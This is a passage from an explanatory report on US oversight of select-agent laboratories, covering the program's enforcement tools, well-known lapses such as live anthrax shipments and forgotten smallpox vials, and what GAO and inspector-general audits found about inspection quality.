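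The table also suggests that the program treats weak protection as more serious than weak paperwork. A plan without enough information on physical security is a low-level finding, whereas a ceiling that an intruder could get past is a moderate one. This ranking is sensible when inspectors can look at the ceiling, but it would make less sense if they had to rely mainly on the written plan.

Severity can increase with repetition. The program may treat a low-level finding as more serious if the laboratory makes the same mistake again.

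### From correction to revocation

Most findings require only a correction. If a laboratory keeps having trouble, the program may watch its progress more closely and inspect it more often.

When an inspection turns up several significant problems, or the same ones recur, the program can offer the laboratory a corrective action plan in a letter that gives it an "opportunity to show cause". The plan is voluntary, but a laboratory that declines must resolve all the problems within 30 days of receiving the inspection report. A laboratory that accepts gets a timetable from the program and must send progress reports. If it breaks the agreement, the program may suspend its registration until it has fixed everything. The plan is useful for problems that take more than a month to fix, such as a faulty ventilation system, as long as they don't create an imminent danger.

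For a more urgent problem, the program can order immediate action. It can stop work with one agent, by one principal investigator or in one room while the rest of the laboratory keeps working. The program's examples of such problems include a level 3 laboratory without the required inward airflow, a Tier 1 agent behind fewer than three barriers, and a registered area where people without federal approval control entry and have access to the agents. The invented laboratory might therefore have to lock out the technicians at once, well before it receives its final report.

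A full suspension applies to the whole entity, which must stop using its agents but may keep them in secure storage. The program can suspend an entity for any violation that presents an imminent danger. It also lists specific grounds, including a release that infects a worker, the absence of a Responsible Official, and a pattern of failing to keep or produce the required records. The program refers every full suspension to another agency for investigation.

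Revocation is for entities that are unwilling or unable to follow the rules and therefore present a threat, or that can't keep their agents secure even in storage. An entity that loses its certificate must immediately stop using the agents, secure them and follow the government's instructions for disposing of them.

### Fines, criminal referrals and appeals

Inspectors can't fine a laboratory. CDC refers cases to HHS's inspector general and recommends a penalty, while the USDA side of the program refers its cases to an enforcement office within APHIS. The usual reasons for a referral are a suspension, knowingly submitting false information, or a continued failure to fix repeated problems.

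HHS's maximum fines are now $435,272 for an individual and $870,549 for an organisation, according to its *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026), which took effect on 28 January 2026. The limits apply to each violation, so the total for one laboratory could be higher. The program's infographics still give the original limits of $250,000 and $500,000. The current figures are unlikely to rise this year, because the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment for federal agencies after a government shutdown left it without the inflation figure it needed, according to *2026 civil penalty increases cancelled*, an article from Lion, a compliance training company.

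The inspector general considers how serious the violation was when setting a fine. The regulation, in a copy on the website CustomsMobile, lists several aggravating circumstances. One is that the Responsible Official took part in the violation or should have known about it. Another is that the violation helped an unauthorised person get access to an agent, or exposed someone to it. Administrative law judges can hear disputes about fines, and an appeals board within HHS makes the final decision.

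If officials have reason to believe someone has committed a federal crime, they may refer the case to the FBI. These crimes include knowingly possessing a select agent without registration and sending the program a document one knows to be false. A referral can proceed alongside a suspension or a fine.

If HHS denies, suspends or revokes a laboratory's registration, the laboratory has 30 calendar days to appeal in writing to the Secretary of HHS. An individual who loses access approval has 180 days. A denial or revocation stays in force until the Secretary decides the appeal. Under the regulation, the Secretary's decision is final within the government, although the case may have started with inspectors from CDC, which is part of HHS.

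This right of appeal does not cover ordinary findings in an inspection report. If the invented university thought its drawer was secure enough, it could dispute the finding with the program, but it could not appeal to the Secretary unless it lost its registration over the dispute.

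## What have reported lapses shown that inspections caught or missed?

In most of the well-known lapses at American laboratories, someone other than a federal inspector discovered the problem, often after inspectors had visited. A more careful inspection might have caught some of these problems. In other cases, the pathogen was somewhere no inspector had reason to look, or the laboratory was following a written procedure that didn't work.

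### The infection that Texas A&M did not report

In February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University helped clean a chamber in which her colleagues exposed animals to airborne *Brucella*. She caught brucellosis and was ill for weeks before doctors identified it. The university told CDC only in April 2007, under pressure from the Sunshine Project. In June the group revealed that the university had also not reported blood tests showing signs of exposure to *Coxiella burnetii* in three other workers.

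CDC appears to have made a routine inspection of the university in February 2006, within weeks of the accident, without learning of it. Inspectors depend heavily on records and interviews, and an infection that nobody reports may not show up in either.

CDC suspended all the university's work with select agents on 30 June 2007 and sent a much larger team the next month. This time the inspectors found that the infected researcher had no approval to work with *Brucella*, that other people had also had access without approval, and that the university could not account for some of its vials. The university paid a $1 million fine in 2008, then the largest in the program's history, and resumed its work later that year.

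Inspectors missed the infection because the university did not report it. That is a weaker excuse for overlooking the unapproved access and missing vials, which routine checks of the logs and inventory can reveal. Inspectors found these only after a pressure group gave them a reason to look closely.

### Dead samples that were still alive

Laboratories often need dead pathogens, for instance to test a detector safely. They treat the pathogen with heat, chemicals or radiation, which is called inactivation, and then check that nothing grows. Most select agent rules stop applying to a sample once it is reliably dead, and people can handle it with few precautions. If the treatment fails, a live pathogen goes to people who have little protection from it.

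In June 2014, one of CDC's own laboratories in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid, using a method adapted from work on less hardy bacteria. Staff incubated a sample, saw no growth after 24 hours, and sent the treated material to colleagues in lower-containment laboratories. The staff who had run the test happened to leave the plates in the incubator, and about a week later one of them noticed growth. Dozens of employees took antibiotics as a precaution, and none became ill.

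APHIS inspects CDC's own laboratories so that CDC does not inspect itself. When APHIS investigated, it found other faults, including select agents in unlocked refrigerators and expired disinfectant. CDC's director closed the laboratory and temporarily stopped transfers from all of CDC's high-containment laboratories. By November 2015, CDC said it had carried out 91 recommendations from reviews of its safety lapses, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, a study of how federal departments manage their own laboratories.

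The Army made a similar mistake for much longer. Dugway Proving Ground, a test site in Utah, grew anthrax spores, irradiated them and sent them to other laboratories as dead. In May 2015 a Maryland company tried to culture one of these samples, and it grew. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Generally Complied With Federal Requirements*, a review of NIH's own shipments prompted by the Army's mistake, reports that Dugway had sent live anthrax to 194 laboratories in the United States and other countries. The shipments went back about 12 years. When the Defense Department tested Dugway's remaining stock, it found live spores in more than half of the batches. Some people who had handled the samples took antibiotics, but nobody is known to have fallen ill.

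Dugway was a registered laboratory, so inspectors must have visited several times in those years. It had an inactivation procedure and tested for surviving spores, and inspectors could have confirmed both. But no federal standard specified how much radiation was enough or how much of each batch to test, so an inspector would have struggled to cite the procedure as a violation. The customers do not seem to have checked much either, since nearly 200 laboratories received live spores before one reported the problem.

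### What GAO found about failed inactivation

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (GAO-16-642, 2016) examined how often incomplete inactivation occurred from 2003 to 2015. The program knew of 10 incidents and GAO found another 11, so the program had initially missed more than half of the 21 known cases. The incidents involved several pathogens and different types of laboratory. GAO counted incidents rather than recipients, since Dugway's shipments alone went to far more than 21 laboratories.

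GAO concluded that the true number of failed inactivations is unknown. One important reason was that the program's reporting forms did not require laboratories to identify an incident as a failed inactivation. A laboratory could therefore report a release correctly without the program recognising its cause. The program may already have had some of the 11 extra cases on file as ordinary releases. GAO also recommended clear, consistent definitions of inactivation across the program, NIH and the main federal biosafety manual.

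Because the program could not identify these incidents, it did not know how often or why they happened and had little basis for advising laboratories how to avoid them. The federal government offered limited guidance on developing methods and validating them (showing that they are scientifically sound and give consistent results). Laboratories interpreted "validated" differently, some more rigorously than others. The science also had gaps, so better guidance alone would not have settled every question.

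GAO's other main criticism concerned enforcement. The program had referred incidents at various laboratories for investigation, but not two that occurred at HHS itself in 2014. HHS and USDA had agreed in writing to handle incidents consistently, yet the program had no consistent written criteria for deciding which ones to refer. GAO did not allege favouritism, but without such criteria the program would struggle to show that it had treated its own department fairly. GAO also repeated an earlier description of federal oversight as "fragmented and self-policing".

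GAO made six recommendations, and both departments agreed with them. The recommendations covered common definitions, written criteria for referrals, better forms, research into inactivation, guidance on validating methods, and records of where laboratories send inactivated material. A laboratory that discovers a failure needs those records to find every sample.

In 2017 HHS and USDA added inactivation requirements to the select agent regulations. A laboratory must now validate its inactivation method, test for surviving agent and keep a certificate for the inactivated material. Inspectors at Dugway could now check its inactivation work against these requirements.

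Validation still takes expertise. In November 2025 the biosafety committee at Rocky Mountain Laboratories (RML), an NIH site in Hamilton, Montana, considered new ways to inactivate orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. Every test sample was negative, according to the minutes (NIH, 2025). But the committee could not tell how much virus one of the tests had covered, and a member noticed that the written procedure allowed for more cells than the scientists had tested. The committee postponed its decision pending an explanation from the scientists. Dugway needed someone to ask that kind of question, and an inspector with a few days to cover the whole site may not get to it.

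### Smallpox and ricin that nobody was looking for

On 1 July 2014, government scientists found six vials of smallpox virus, probably from the 1950s, in a cardboard box in a cold storage room on NIH's campus in Bethesda, Maryland. They were clearing out the room, which belonged to the Food and Drug Administration, as the agency prepared to move its laboratory elsewhere. An international agreement allows only two laboratories in the world to keep the virus, one at CDC in Atlanta and the other in Russia. CDC found that the virus in two of the vials could still grow, and it destroyed all six the following year.

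The smallpox vials found at NIH had been in storage for about 60 years, since before the program began. Inspectors visited registered rooms on the campus, but nobody had registered the storage room that held the vials for smallpox because nobody knew the virus was there. An inventory check would not have helped, since it compares a freezer's contents with a list that did not include the vials. NIH then searched its other storage rooms and found more forgotten material, including a bottle of ricin about a century old.

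The Federal Emergency Management Agency trains emergency workers at the Center for Domestic Preparedness in Alabama. From about 2011, the centre ran exercises on detecting toxins with what its staff believed was a weak extract of ricin. The supplier was actually sending the whole toxin, which is far more dangerous. Thousands of people had taken the course by late 2016, when the centre queried the supplier's paperwork, learned what it had been using and stopped the exercises. Nobody is known to have been poisoned. The supplier maintained that it had labelled the toxin correctly.

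The program probably never inspected the centre, because it seems to have held less ricin than the exemption limit, which was then 100 milligrams per investigator. The limit is now ten times higher, so a similar site would be even less likely to need a certificate.

### Fort Detrick, where inspectors stopped the work

Inspection appears to have worked in 2019 at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. After a flood in May 2018 damaged the steam plant that sterilised waste water from its high-containment laboratories, the institute switched to a chemical system. In June 2019, CDC inspectors found mechanical problems with the new system, including leaks inside the building, and found that staff were not following some safety procedures.

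In July, CDC suspended the institute's registration and ordered it to stop work with select agents. The Army reported no infections and no escape of an agent from the site. The institute had to repair the system and retrain staff before it could restart. It resumed some of the work in November 2019 and the rest in March 2020.

Inspectors were well placed to find these faults because they could examine the equipment, watch people at work, and compare what they saw with written procedures. They were also willing to close one of the country's most important biodefence laboratories for months, although it belonged to another part of the government. However, the institute had already been using the chemical system for some time before the inspection stopped the problem.

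The institute confirmed the halt to the press, but CDC declined to give details about the reasons, citing national security. Journalists later obtained redacted records of the findings.

### An accident at Rocky Mountain Laboratories, 2025

An accident and a criminal case about imported samples have recently drawn attention to RML, which has a biosafety level 4 laboratory. Critics of the laboratory often raise the two together, but the evidence for them is very different.

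The biosafety officer's report in the minutes of the committee's 20 November 2025 meeting notes that RML sent a Form 3 to the program on 13 November. That form is used to report a theft, loss or release, and the entry does not specify which occurred or name the agent. On its own, the entry is not evidence that anyone stole a pathogen.

The explanation came out three months later, when RML and NIH confirmed to a Montana reporter, Abell (2026), that an employee had potentially been exposed to Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus in November and had remained well. NIH later added that a monkey had bitten the employee. *Whistleblower Documents Highlight Serious Safety Concerns for NIH Virus Lab in Montana*, published in the newsletter disinformationchronicle, doubted NIH's account but reprinted part of its statement. NIH gave the date as 13 November, the same day as the Form 3, and said that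 the worker had worn all required equipment and followed every established procedure.

If so, the procedures themselves could have been better. According to minutes from NIH (2025), in December the committee approved more detailed instructions for restraining monkeys in the level 4 laboratory as a follow-up to "the recent incident". It also asked staff to add that they could give an animal a second dose of anaesthetic when necessary.

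Even yearly inspections cannot prevent every bite. The program can reasonably expect a prompt report and a correction, and RML seems to have provided both. Texas A&M, by contrast, took about 14 months to report its *Brucella* infection. According to Bureaucracy Times' *NIH Watchdog Opens Laboratory Vetting Review* (2026), two possible exposures to the virus at RML had been reported by May 2026, presumably including this one.

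### The smuggling charges, 2026

On 25 January 2026, customs officers at Detroit's airport stopped two RML virologists, Vincent Munster and Claude Kwe, who were returning from an mpox outbreak in the Republic of Congo. In a 2 June announcement, *Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Michigan alleges that the men described the contents of a large black case as diagnostics and testing equipment, when it contained 113 vials. Of the 20 vials the FBI had tested by then, 17 contained deactivated mpox virus, one contained chickenpox virus, and two contained only human DNA.

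The virus was apparently harmless. Drew, citing court documents in *Two NIH scientists in Montana charged with 'smuggling' virus*, reported that the FBI tried to grow some of the samples and could not. The charges are conspiracy to smuggle and making false statements, but not theft, and carry a maximum sentence of five years.

An indictment followed on 20 August, according to tdefender's *2 NIH Researchers Indicted for Smuggling Mpox DNA Samples into U.S*, an article from an advocacy outlet. Prosecutors allege that in December 2025 the two men discussed bringing back 100 samples of mpox DNA for sequencing, and that they knew they needed approval and had to declare the samples. If true, this would make an innocent oversight less likely and suggest that they wanted the samples for research.

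Munster's lawyer, Mark J. O'Brien, told a local television station that the case "sounds a lot more salacious than it actually is" (KPAX's *Rocky Mountain Laboratory scientists accused of unlawful transportation of virus samples*). A dozen scientists similarly told Houghton and Allen that any offence seemed to be about paperwork and had put nobody in danger (*American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them*, 2026). One of them, the former CDC official Daniel Jernigan, said that inactive samples carry no risk but that a traveller must have the documents. He remembered reprimands for such lapses but no arrests.

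The paperwork matters because Dugway's customers also believed that their samples were dead. A certificate gives an official some reason to believe that samples are dead before anyone tests the vials. But even if prosecutors prove everything they allege, that would show only that two scientists lied and broke import rules, not that a live select agent escaped or that someone stole one from RML. Both men are presumed innocent, and no court had decided the case by mid-October 2026.

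It would also be unfair to count this as a failure of the program's inspections. The vials came from abroad and never reached the laboratory, so customs officers were the ones in a position to find them. But one alleged remark raises a question about earlier trips. Munster told the officers that they did not need to see his documents and that "I do this all the time", according to the FBI's court filing, quoted in Associated Press' *2 scientists charged with bringing deactivated mpox virus into the US* (2026). He may have meant lawful trips with proper permits. If he did not, inspectors might have been able to find earlier samples in RML's freezers and ask where they had come from.

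NIH says that after the airport stop it secured the relevant rooms, restricted access to them and checked its inventory. It has suspended both men and is investigating internally. A whistleblower alleged that Munster could still enter the laboratory after his detention, but Houghton and Allen report that he lost access soon afterwards. When Dowd (2026) examined the controversy in *Hamilton lab at center of scrutiny*, several other claims about RML were still unverified, including that officials hid accidents.

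In May, Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana wrote to the HHS inspector general about the whistleblower's complaint and asked for scrutiny of RML's safety, security and staff management, according to his office's *DOJ Charges Scientists from Rocky Mountain Laboratory with Smuggling Monkeypox* (2026).

The inspector general announced a review on 15 October (project number OEI-01-26-00560). According to Bureaucracy Times, it will examine how NIH vets RML employees who have access to high-risk pathogens. The announcement mentions concerns from members of Congress but does not name Sheehy's letter as the cause. Because the review is about NIH's vetting of its own staff, it may reveal little about how well the program's inspectors have done their work at RML.

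### Who discovered each problem

| Who discovered it | Case | Time before discovery | Had the program inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program inspectors | Fort Detrick waste-water system and safety procedures, 2019 | Probably months | Yes; an inspection found the faults |
| The laboratory's own staff | Live anthrax at CDC, 2014 | About a week | Yes, but not this batch |
| The laboratory's own staff | Monkey bite at RML, 2025 | Reported the same day | Yes, every year |
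| Staff clearing a storage room | Smallpox vials in Bethesda, 2014 | About 60 years | Other rooms on the campus |
| The user, after querying the supplier | Ricin at the Alabama training centre, 2016 | About five years | Probably not |
| A customer | Live anthrax from Dugway, 2015 | About 12 years | Yes, probably several times |
| A pressure group requesting records | Unreported infection at Texas A&M, 2007 | About 14 months | Yes, apparently within weeks of the accident |
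| Customs officers | Vials in Detroit, 2026 (charges not proved) | On arrival | Not applicable; the vials never reached RML |

Inspectors discovered only one of these eight problems, but that is not a reliable measure of their success rate because the cases are not a random sample. Most became public because something had gone badly wrong or an outsider had exposed the problem. When an inspector finds a faulty alarm and the laboratory repairs it, the details normally stay confidential, so the public rarely hears about ordinary successes. The halt at Fort Detrick was an exception because it was too large to go unnoticed.

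The list also leaves out any lapses that nobody has discovered yet. There could well be some, since Dugway shipped live anthrax for 12 years and the smallpox vials sat in a box for about 60 years before anyone noticed.

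## What have auditors found about the quality of the inspections?

Auditors can examine ordinary inspections as well as those linked to well-known lapses. By September 2020, GAO and the inspectors general of HHS and USDA had produced at least 17 reviews relevant to the program, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Historical Program Reviews & Reports*. The most useful appeared between 2012 and 2018, so they describe the program as it was several years ago.

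These auditors mostly checked procedure, such as whether inspectors visited on time, had enough training and followed the program's own rules. None of them set out to measure whether inspections prevent infections or thefts, which is much harder to determine.

### GAO's review of 2017

Members of a House committee asked for a review in May 2015, after several accidents at federal laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for better oversight of high-containment labs*, an article from an infectious disease news service. GAO published the result, GAO-18-145, in October 2017. It judged the program against five elements of effective oversight, which it had already used for nuclear safety and for oil and gas, where accidents are rare but can do great damage:

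- Independence: the overseer is structurally separate from the organisations it oversees.
- Ability to perform reviews: it has the access and working knowledge to check whether they follow the rules.
- Technical expertise: it has enough staff who can judge safety and security.
- Transparency: it gives key information to the people most affected.
- Enforcement authority: it has clear and sufficient power to make organisations comply.

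GAO's staff read the program's rules, checklists, inspection data and internal reviews, and interviewed officials and inspectors. They spoke to representatives of 18 registered laboratories of different kinds. They also worked with the National Academy of Sciences to bring together 18 experts for two days, including microbiologists and specialists in airline, food and nuclear safety.

This method is good at finding weaknesses in how the program is organised. But GAO's judgement was qualitative, and it warned that its findings from the 18 laboratories could not be generalised to all 276 then registered. GAO also relied on documents and interviews, and did not reinspect laboratories to see what the inspectors had missed.

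GAO found shortcomings under all five headings. HHS and USDA agreed with all 11 of its recommendations.

### Agencies that inspect their own laboratories

CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that work with select agents, and both employ the inspectors who enforce the rules. An inspector who finds a serious fault in one of these laboratories may have to stop colleagues' work and embarrass their shared employer.

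The agencies had taken some steps to reduce this conflict. In 2003 CDC moved its part of the program into an office that had no registered laboratories. In 2012 the two agencies agreed that APHIS would lead all inspections of CDC's laboratories, and in March 2015 they also agreed that CDC would lead inspections of all of USDA's laboratories.

APHIS then broke the new rule at least three times in 2015. It led inspections of a laboratory that belonged to the Agricultural Research Service (another part of USDA), one that the Service ran with APHIS scientists, and one that APHIS owned. APHIS officials told GAO that they had overlooked the amendment. Nobody had a procedure for checking that the agencies kept to their agreement.

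Swapping the lead inspectors also solves only part of the problem. CDC's inspectors know more about human pathogens, so they still took part in inspections of CDC's laboratories. Some APHIS inspectors said they depended on CDC colleagues for knowledge they lacked. The person who best understands the experiment may therefore not be independent of the laboratory, even though the lead inspector is.

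Since December 2017, a joint procedure has required APHIS to lead inspections at CDC's laboratories and CDC to lead them at APHIS's. The procedure is narrower than the rule APHIS broke, because it seems to leave APHIS free to inspect other USDA laboratories. Similarly, CDC can lead inspections at other parts of HHS, such as NIH. CDC officials saw no conflict of interest in that, but CDC and NIH answer to the same Secretary, who also decides appeals against suspensions.

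### Too much counting of vials?

Most of the laboratory representatives who spoke to GAO thought the inspections were thorough and generally fair. The main complaint, shared by many representatives and many of the experts, was that inspectors spent too much time counting vials and checking inventory records. Some representatives also described slow checks of whether a nickname such as "Rob" in one record matched "Robert" in another.

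Counting vials can reveal that one is missing, but pathogens reproduce, so a thief could take a little material from a vial, grow more elsewhere and leave the count unchanged. In the hypothetical university with the key in the drawer, a full count of the freezer would not have shown whether one of the technicians had done this.

According to the experts, the program had focused more on security than on biosafety because Congress created it in response to terrorism. But the recent serious incidents had been failures of biosafety, and no laboratory had reported a theft since reporting became mandatory in 2003. Some experts thought inspectors had done too little to verify that laboratory procedures were safe and effective, and that this may have contributed to the accidental releases of 2014 and 2015.

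Senior APHIS officials replied that the program had a mandate to focus on security. They also said security is easier to inspect, because an inspector can see whether a door has a lock but can't easily measure whether people carry out procedures safely. The program held that laboratories, not inspectors, were responsible for validating procedures.

The lack of reported thefts supports the critics less than it appears to. Thefts may be rare because the locks, background checks and inventories work, in which case relaxing them would be unwise. A careful theft might also go unnoticed, for the reason the experts themselves gave. Their argument against counting vials is stronger, because it does not depend on how often people try to steal them.

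### Inspectors with too much to do

In August 2017, CDC had 51 inspector positions, seven of them vacant, and APHIS had 11, up from seven in 2015. Nearly all the inspectors had advanced degrees, many of them doctorates in microbiology or veterinary medicine. APHIS's inspectors generally spent 50–75% of their time travelling, while CDC capped its inspectors' travel at 40%. The inspectors also wrote reports, answered laboratories' questions and processed requests to change registrations.

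The workload delayed inspection reports and approvals. CDC missed its 30-day target for 27% of its inspection reports in 2016, and one report took 224 business days. A laboratory that waits that long for its report may be slow to correct the problems inspectors found. One laboratory told GAO that it lost a grant because the program took more than a year to approve a change to its registration.

At APHIS, a security specialist was also inspecting ventilation systems, which was outside his field. Ventilation helps keep pathogens inside a laboratory, so his lack of expertise was a risk. APHIS hired a facilities specialist in August 2017. Inspectors from both agencies said they needed more training in new laboratory techniques and equipment but rarely had the time or money to attend outside courses.

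Internal reviews at CDC and APHIS found that inspectors differed in skill, knowledge of the regulations and how they inspected, so a laboratory's result could depend on who inspected it. Several laboratories complained that inspectors treated their own ideas of good practice as legal requirements.

### Little openness, and no fines for federal laboratories

GAO was more concerned about what laboratories could learn from one another's accidents than about what the public could read. Many laboratory representatives said the program should tell them more about accidents elsewhere, to help them avoid repeating them. They disagreed about whether the public needed more information, and many thought it already received enough. Some laboratories at Fort Detrick and in Galveston had chosen to publish details of their own incidents, so laboratories did not always prefer secrecy.

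GAO found that the program had adequate enforcement powers but used them inconsistently. From 2003 to 2016 it suspended or revoked 10 registrations, only one of them at a federal laboratory, and no federal laboratory had ever had to pay a fine. The HHS inspector general had decided not to fine federal laboratories because the money would only move from one part of the government to another. The office also thought that other measures, such as corrective action plans, did more to improve compliance. USDA said it would consider fining federal laboratories.

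The argument about money is sound as accounting, but a fine also shows the public and other laboratories that a violation was serious. Without fines, the program has to choose between fairly mild measures and closing some or all of a federal laboratory. CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, an internal review from 2015, had already described the enforcement options as limited and hard to match to the range of findings. It recommended a trial in which inspectors would score findings by severity. In September 2017 the program finished a guide for this scoring, the forerunner of the three levels it uses now.

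### How other regulators do it

GAO visited Great Britain and Canada, interviewed officials from four other European countries, and looked at American regulators of other industries. These comparisons rest largely on what the regulators said about their own work. GAO did not compare accident rates, so the comparisons show that other arrangements are workable but not that they are safer.

In Great Britain, the Health and Safety Executive owns none of the laboratories it inspects for biosafety. A separate counter-terrorism office oversees security for the most dangerous pathogens. Canada has not solved the problem of independence, because its main regulator is in the same department as some of the laboratories it regulates, much as in the United States.

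Neither country's inspectors count vials at every inspection, because officials had not found strict inventory rules effective at reducing biosafety risks. Both countries also regulate potentially hazardous pathogens in general, which in Canada means thousands, whereas the American program covered only the 66 agents then on its list. It did not cover West Nile virus, for example, although laboratories may handle that virus in high containment.

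Covering more laboratories means inspecting each one less often. The British regulator visits its highest-containment laboratories at least once a year, but it lacks the resources to visit every laboratory at the next level down, so it selects among those by risk. The American program inspects every registered laboratory at least once every three years.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power, goes much further than any laboratory regulator. It permanently stations at least two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, where they visit control rooms, read logbooks and watch repairs. It also publishes its inspection reports, minus some information that terrorists might use. NRC officials told GAO that secrecy can lead to distrust. A resident inspector would be excessive for a laboratory that stores a few vials of toxin, but might make sense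 at a large site with level 4 laboratories.

Canada also protects people who report accidents. If someone working under a licence reports an accidental release, prosecutors generally can't use that information against them in a later criminal case unless it was false or misleading. This gives staff a reason to report a release even if an inspector wouldn't have found it.

### What became of the 11 recommendations

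GAO has closed all 11 recommendations as implemented. It addressed six to APHIS and five to CDC, but CDC's five matched five of APHIS's, so only six were distinct.

| GAO's recommendation | What the agencies did |
|---|---|
| Put in writing how the head of APHIS's part of the program reports to APHIS's leadership | Wrote a procedure in April 2018, with monthly meetings |
| Make sure the agencies keep to their agreement on inspecting each other | Wrote a joint procedure in December 2017, and now check who is leading before and after each inspection |
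| Regularly assess risks to the program's independence | Hired an outside reviewer, who made eight recommendations in March 2019 |
| Identify the riskiest laboratory activities and direct inspections at them | Scored each laboratory on its registration and its compliance record |
| Decide what else to share with laboratories | Agreed to share common violations, common equipment failures and good practice |
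| Plan jointly for staff and training | Assessed needs together, and created 12 courses for new inspectors and six for experienced ones |

GAO marks a recommendation "implemented" when it is satisfied with the agencies' response, and here it relied partly on what program officials told it. GAO can do this without anyone having shown that the inspections improved.

The agencies' response on risk seems the weakest. GAO had asked them to work out which activities are most dangerous, and they responded with a score for each laboratory. The score takes some account of the kind of work a laboratory does, and helps the program decide which laboratories to inspect and how often. But inspectors can't use it to decide whether to spend their time on site counting vials or watching someone inactivate a virus.

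### What CDC's inspection records show

HHS OIG's *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017) has the best figures on routine inspections. The auditors analysed the program's database for 2013 to 2015 and interviewed CDC staff. In those three years CDC carried out 500 inspections at 275 laboratories. It completed a renewal inspection at 227 of the 233 laboratories that were registered for the whole period, and made at least one visit of another kind to each of the other six.

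The inspectors recorded 8,111 findings, which the auditors treated as potential violations. Every laboratory had at least two, and the median was 22. About 31% of the findings concerned biosafety and 29% concerned security. This suggests inspectors did not neglect biosafety as much as the experts at GAO's meeting feared, although the number of findings doesn't measure how much time inspectors spent on each subject or how serious the problems were.

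CDC wanted about 30% of its inspections to be unannounced. Only 9% were in 2013 and 2014, but 40% were in 2015. Officials said they announced more visits in the first two years because the rules had recently changed and they wanted to teach the changes to as many staff as possible. That aim is reasonable, but it means the inspections were partly training sessions.

The auditors also compared what the two kinds of visit turned up:

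| Type of inspection | Announced: number | Announced: median findings | Unannounced: number | Unannounced: median findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal | 262 | 13 | 11 | 22 |
| Compliance | 5 | 5 | 20 | 9 |
| Verification | 66 | 14 | 64 | 9 |

Unannounced renewal and compliance inspections had more findings than announced ones, and unannounced verification visits had fewer, but surprise may not be the cause. CDC had no formal policy for deciding which visits to announce. If it tended to surprise laboratories that it already suspected, they would have had more findings anyway. There were also only 11 unannounced renewals. CDC could test the effect of surprise by choosing at random which laboratories to warn. HHS OIG suggested only that CDC analyse whether unannounced visits were more effective.

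In February 2017, the program decided to stop announcing verification visits, the only type in the table for which unannounced visits had produced fewer findings than announced ones. It now announces the remote ones.

HHS OIG was also concerned about how CDC judged risk. CDC was drafting a risk score for each laboratory but had no way to combine it with other information, such as earlier accidents or enforcement actions. Nearly three-quarters of the laboratories had reported no theft, loss or release in three years, and CDC officials worried that some were not reporting incidents. A laboratory with no reports may therefore be safe or may be withholding them, and a risk score has to allow for both.

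The study made no formal recommendations, so CDC did not have to accept or reject any.

### When laboratories inspect themselves

The following year, the same office looked at the annual inspections that laboratories must carry out on themselves. HHS OIG's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018) drew on inspection records and surveys of 21 laboratories and 24 CDC inspectors. The auditors chose the laboratories to cover a range of types and sizes, so the results apply only to those 21.

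Most of the laboratories had done the required internal inspections, but 15 of the 24 CDC inspectors said that, in their experience, laboratories did not always do them thoroughly enough. The laboratories' records supported this. An internal inspection should cover ten sections of the regulations, but the records covered five on average, and none covered all ten.

The auditors then compared each laboratory's own inspection with CDC's renewal inspection in 2015. CDC found problems under an average of five sections of the regulations, while the laboratories found problems under about one. No laboratory found a problem under a section where CDC found none.

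This is some of the best evidence that outside inspectors are useful, because they saw problems that people who worked in the building had missed or had not written down. The comparison is imperfect because six of the 20 laboratories that had inspected themselves did so after CDC's visit, when they may already have fixed what CDC found. But the other 14 inspected themselves about three months before CDC's visit, on average, and had the chance to find the problems themselves. The comparison also doesn't show how much both CDC and the laboratories missed.

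One laboratory carried out no internal inspections for three years because its previous Responsible Official had not understood that they were required. CDC inspected the laboratory only once in that time, in June 2015, and recorded 55 findings, compared with a median of 13 for renewal inspections. CDC caught the failure and the laboratory corrected it under a voluntary plan, but it could last that long because CDC had not visited earlier.

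The auditors also confirmed that inspectors were inconsistent. Eleven of the 21 laboratories and ten of the 24 inspectors said that CDC's inspectors applied the rule on internal inspections differently from one another. One Responsible Official reported that an inspector had cited the laboratory for things that other inspectors had accepted. This inconsistency makes it harder for outsiders, who can't read the inspection reports, to know what passing an inspection means.

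CDC accepted all four of HHS OIG's recommendations, which were to clarify the rule, clarify how inspectors should judge compliance with it, and give more training to both inspectors and laboratories. It promised a written policy and a workshop in August 2018.

### Several inspectors at one laboratory

Some laboratories have had too many inspectors. For *Overlap and Duplication* (2013), GAO analysed agency data, surveyed laboratories and held focus groups with their staff to find out how often different federal agencies inspected the same laboratory and what this cost.

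About 15% of laboratories, mostly the larger ones, had inspections from more than one agency within two years. Transportation officials generally checked different things from CDC and APHIS, but the departments of Defense and Homeland Security often read the same documents, counted the same inventory and interviewed staff about the same subjects. Some inspectors arrived before a laboratory had time to respond to the previous team.

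On average, an inspection cost a laboratory nearly $15,000 and took 380 hours of staff time. GAO could not calculate how much of this was due to duplication. Laboratories said that inspections helped them correct problems but delayed research, and that overlapping inspections damaged morale.

GAO concluded that there was no value in agencies repeating the same work. That may be slightly too strong, since a second team can catch what the first missed. But a laboratory gains little from a second visit if the two teams apply different standards and give it separate lists of corrections.

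The agencies generally agreed with GAO's recommendations to coordinate, inspect jointly where possible and accept one another's results. They carried out 47 joint inspections between autumn 2010 and March 2015, and GAO closed the recommendations as implemented.

### A second look at seven laboratories

USDA's inspector general came closest to testing whether the inspections worked, because its auditors examined individual laboratories that APHIS was responsible for inspecting.

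In 2005, USDA OIG found that APHIS had divided the program between its animal and plant services without coordinating them, and had not made sure that everyone with select agents had registered. APHIS also lacked procedures for consistent and thorough security inspections. A 2006 audit confirmed these problems. APHIS then trained its inspectors, gave them checklists and had them watch security procedures in practice.

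For USDA OIG's *Follow Up on APHIS' Implementation of the Select Agent or Toxin Regulations* (2012), auditors examined seven of 59 laboratories to see whether the new system worked. They found progress, but also violations that APHIS had not detected:

- At four of the seven, people whose federal approval had expired could still enter areas with select agents.
- At five, the Responsible Official or a deputy had no record of the required training.
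- All seven had either failed to train some employees or kept incomplete training records.
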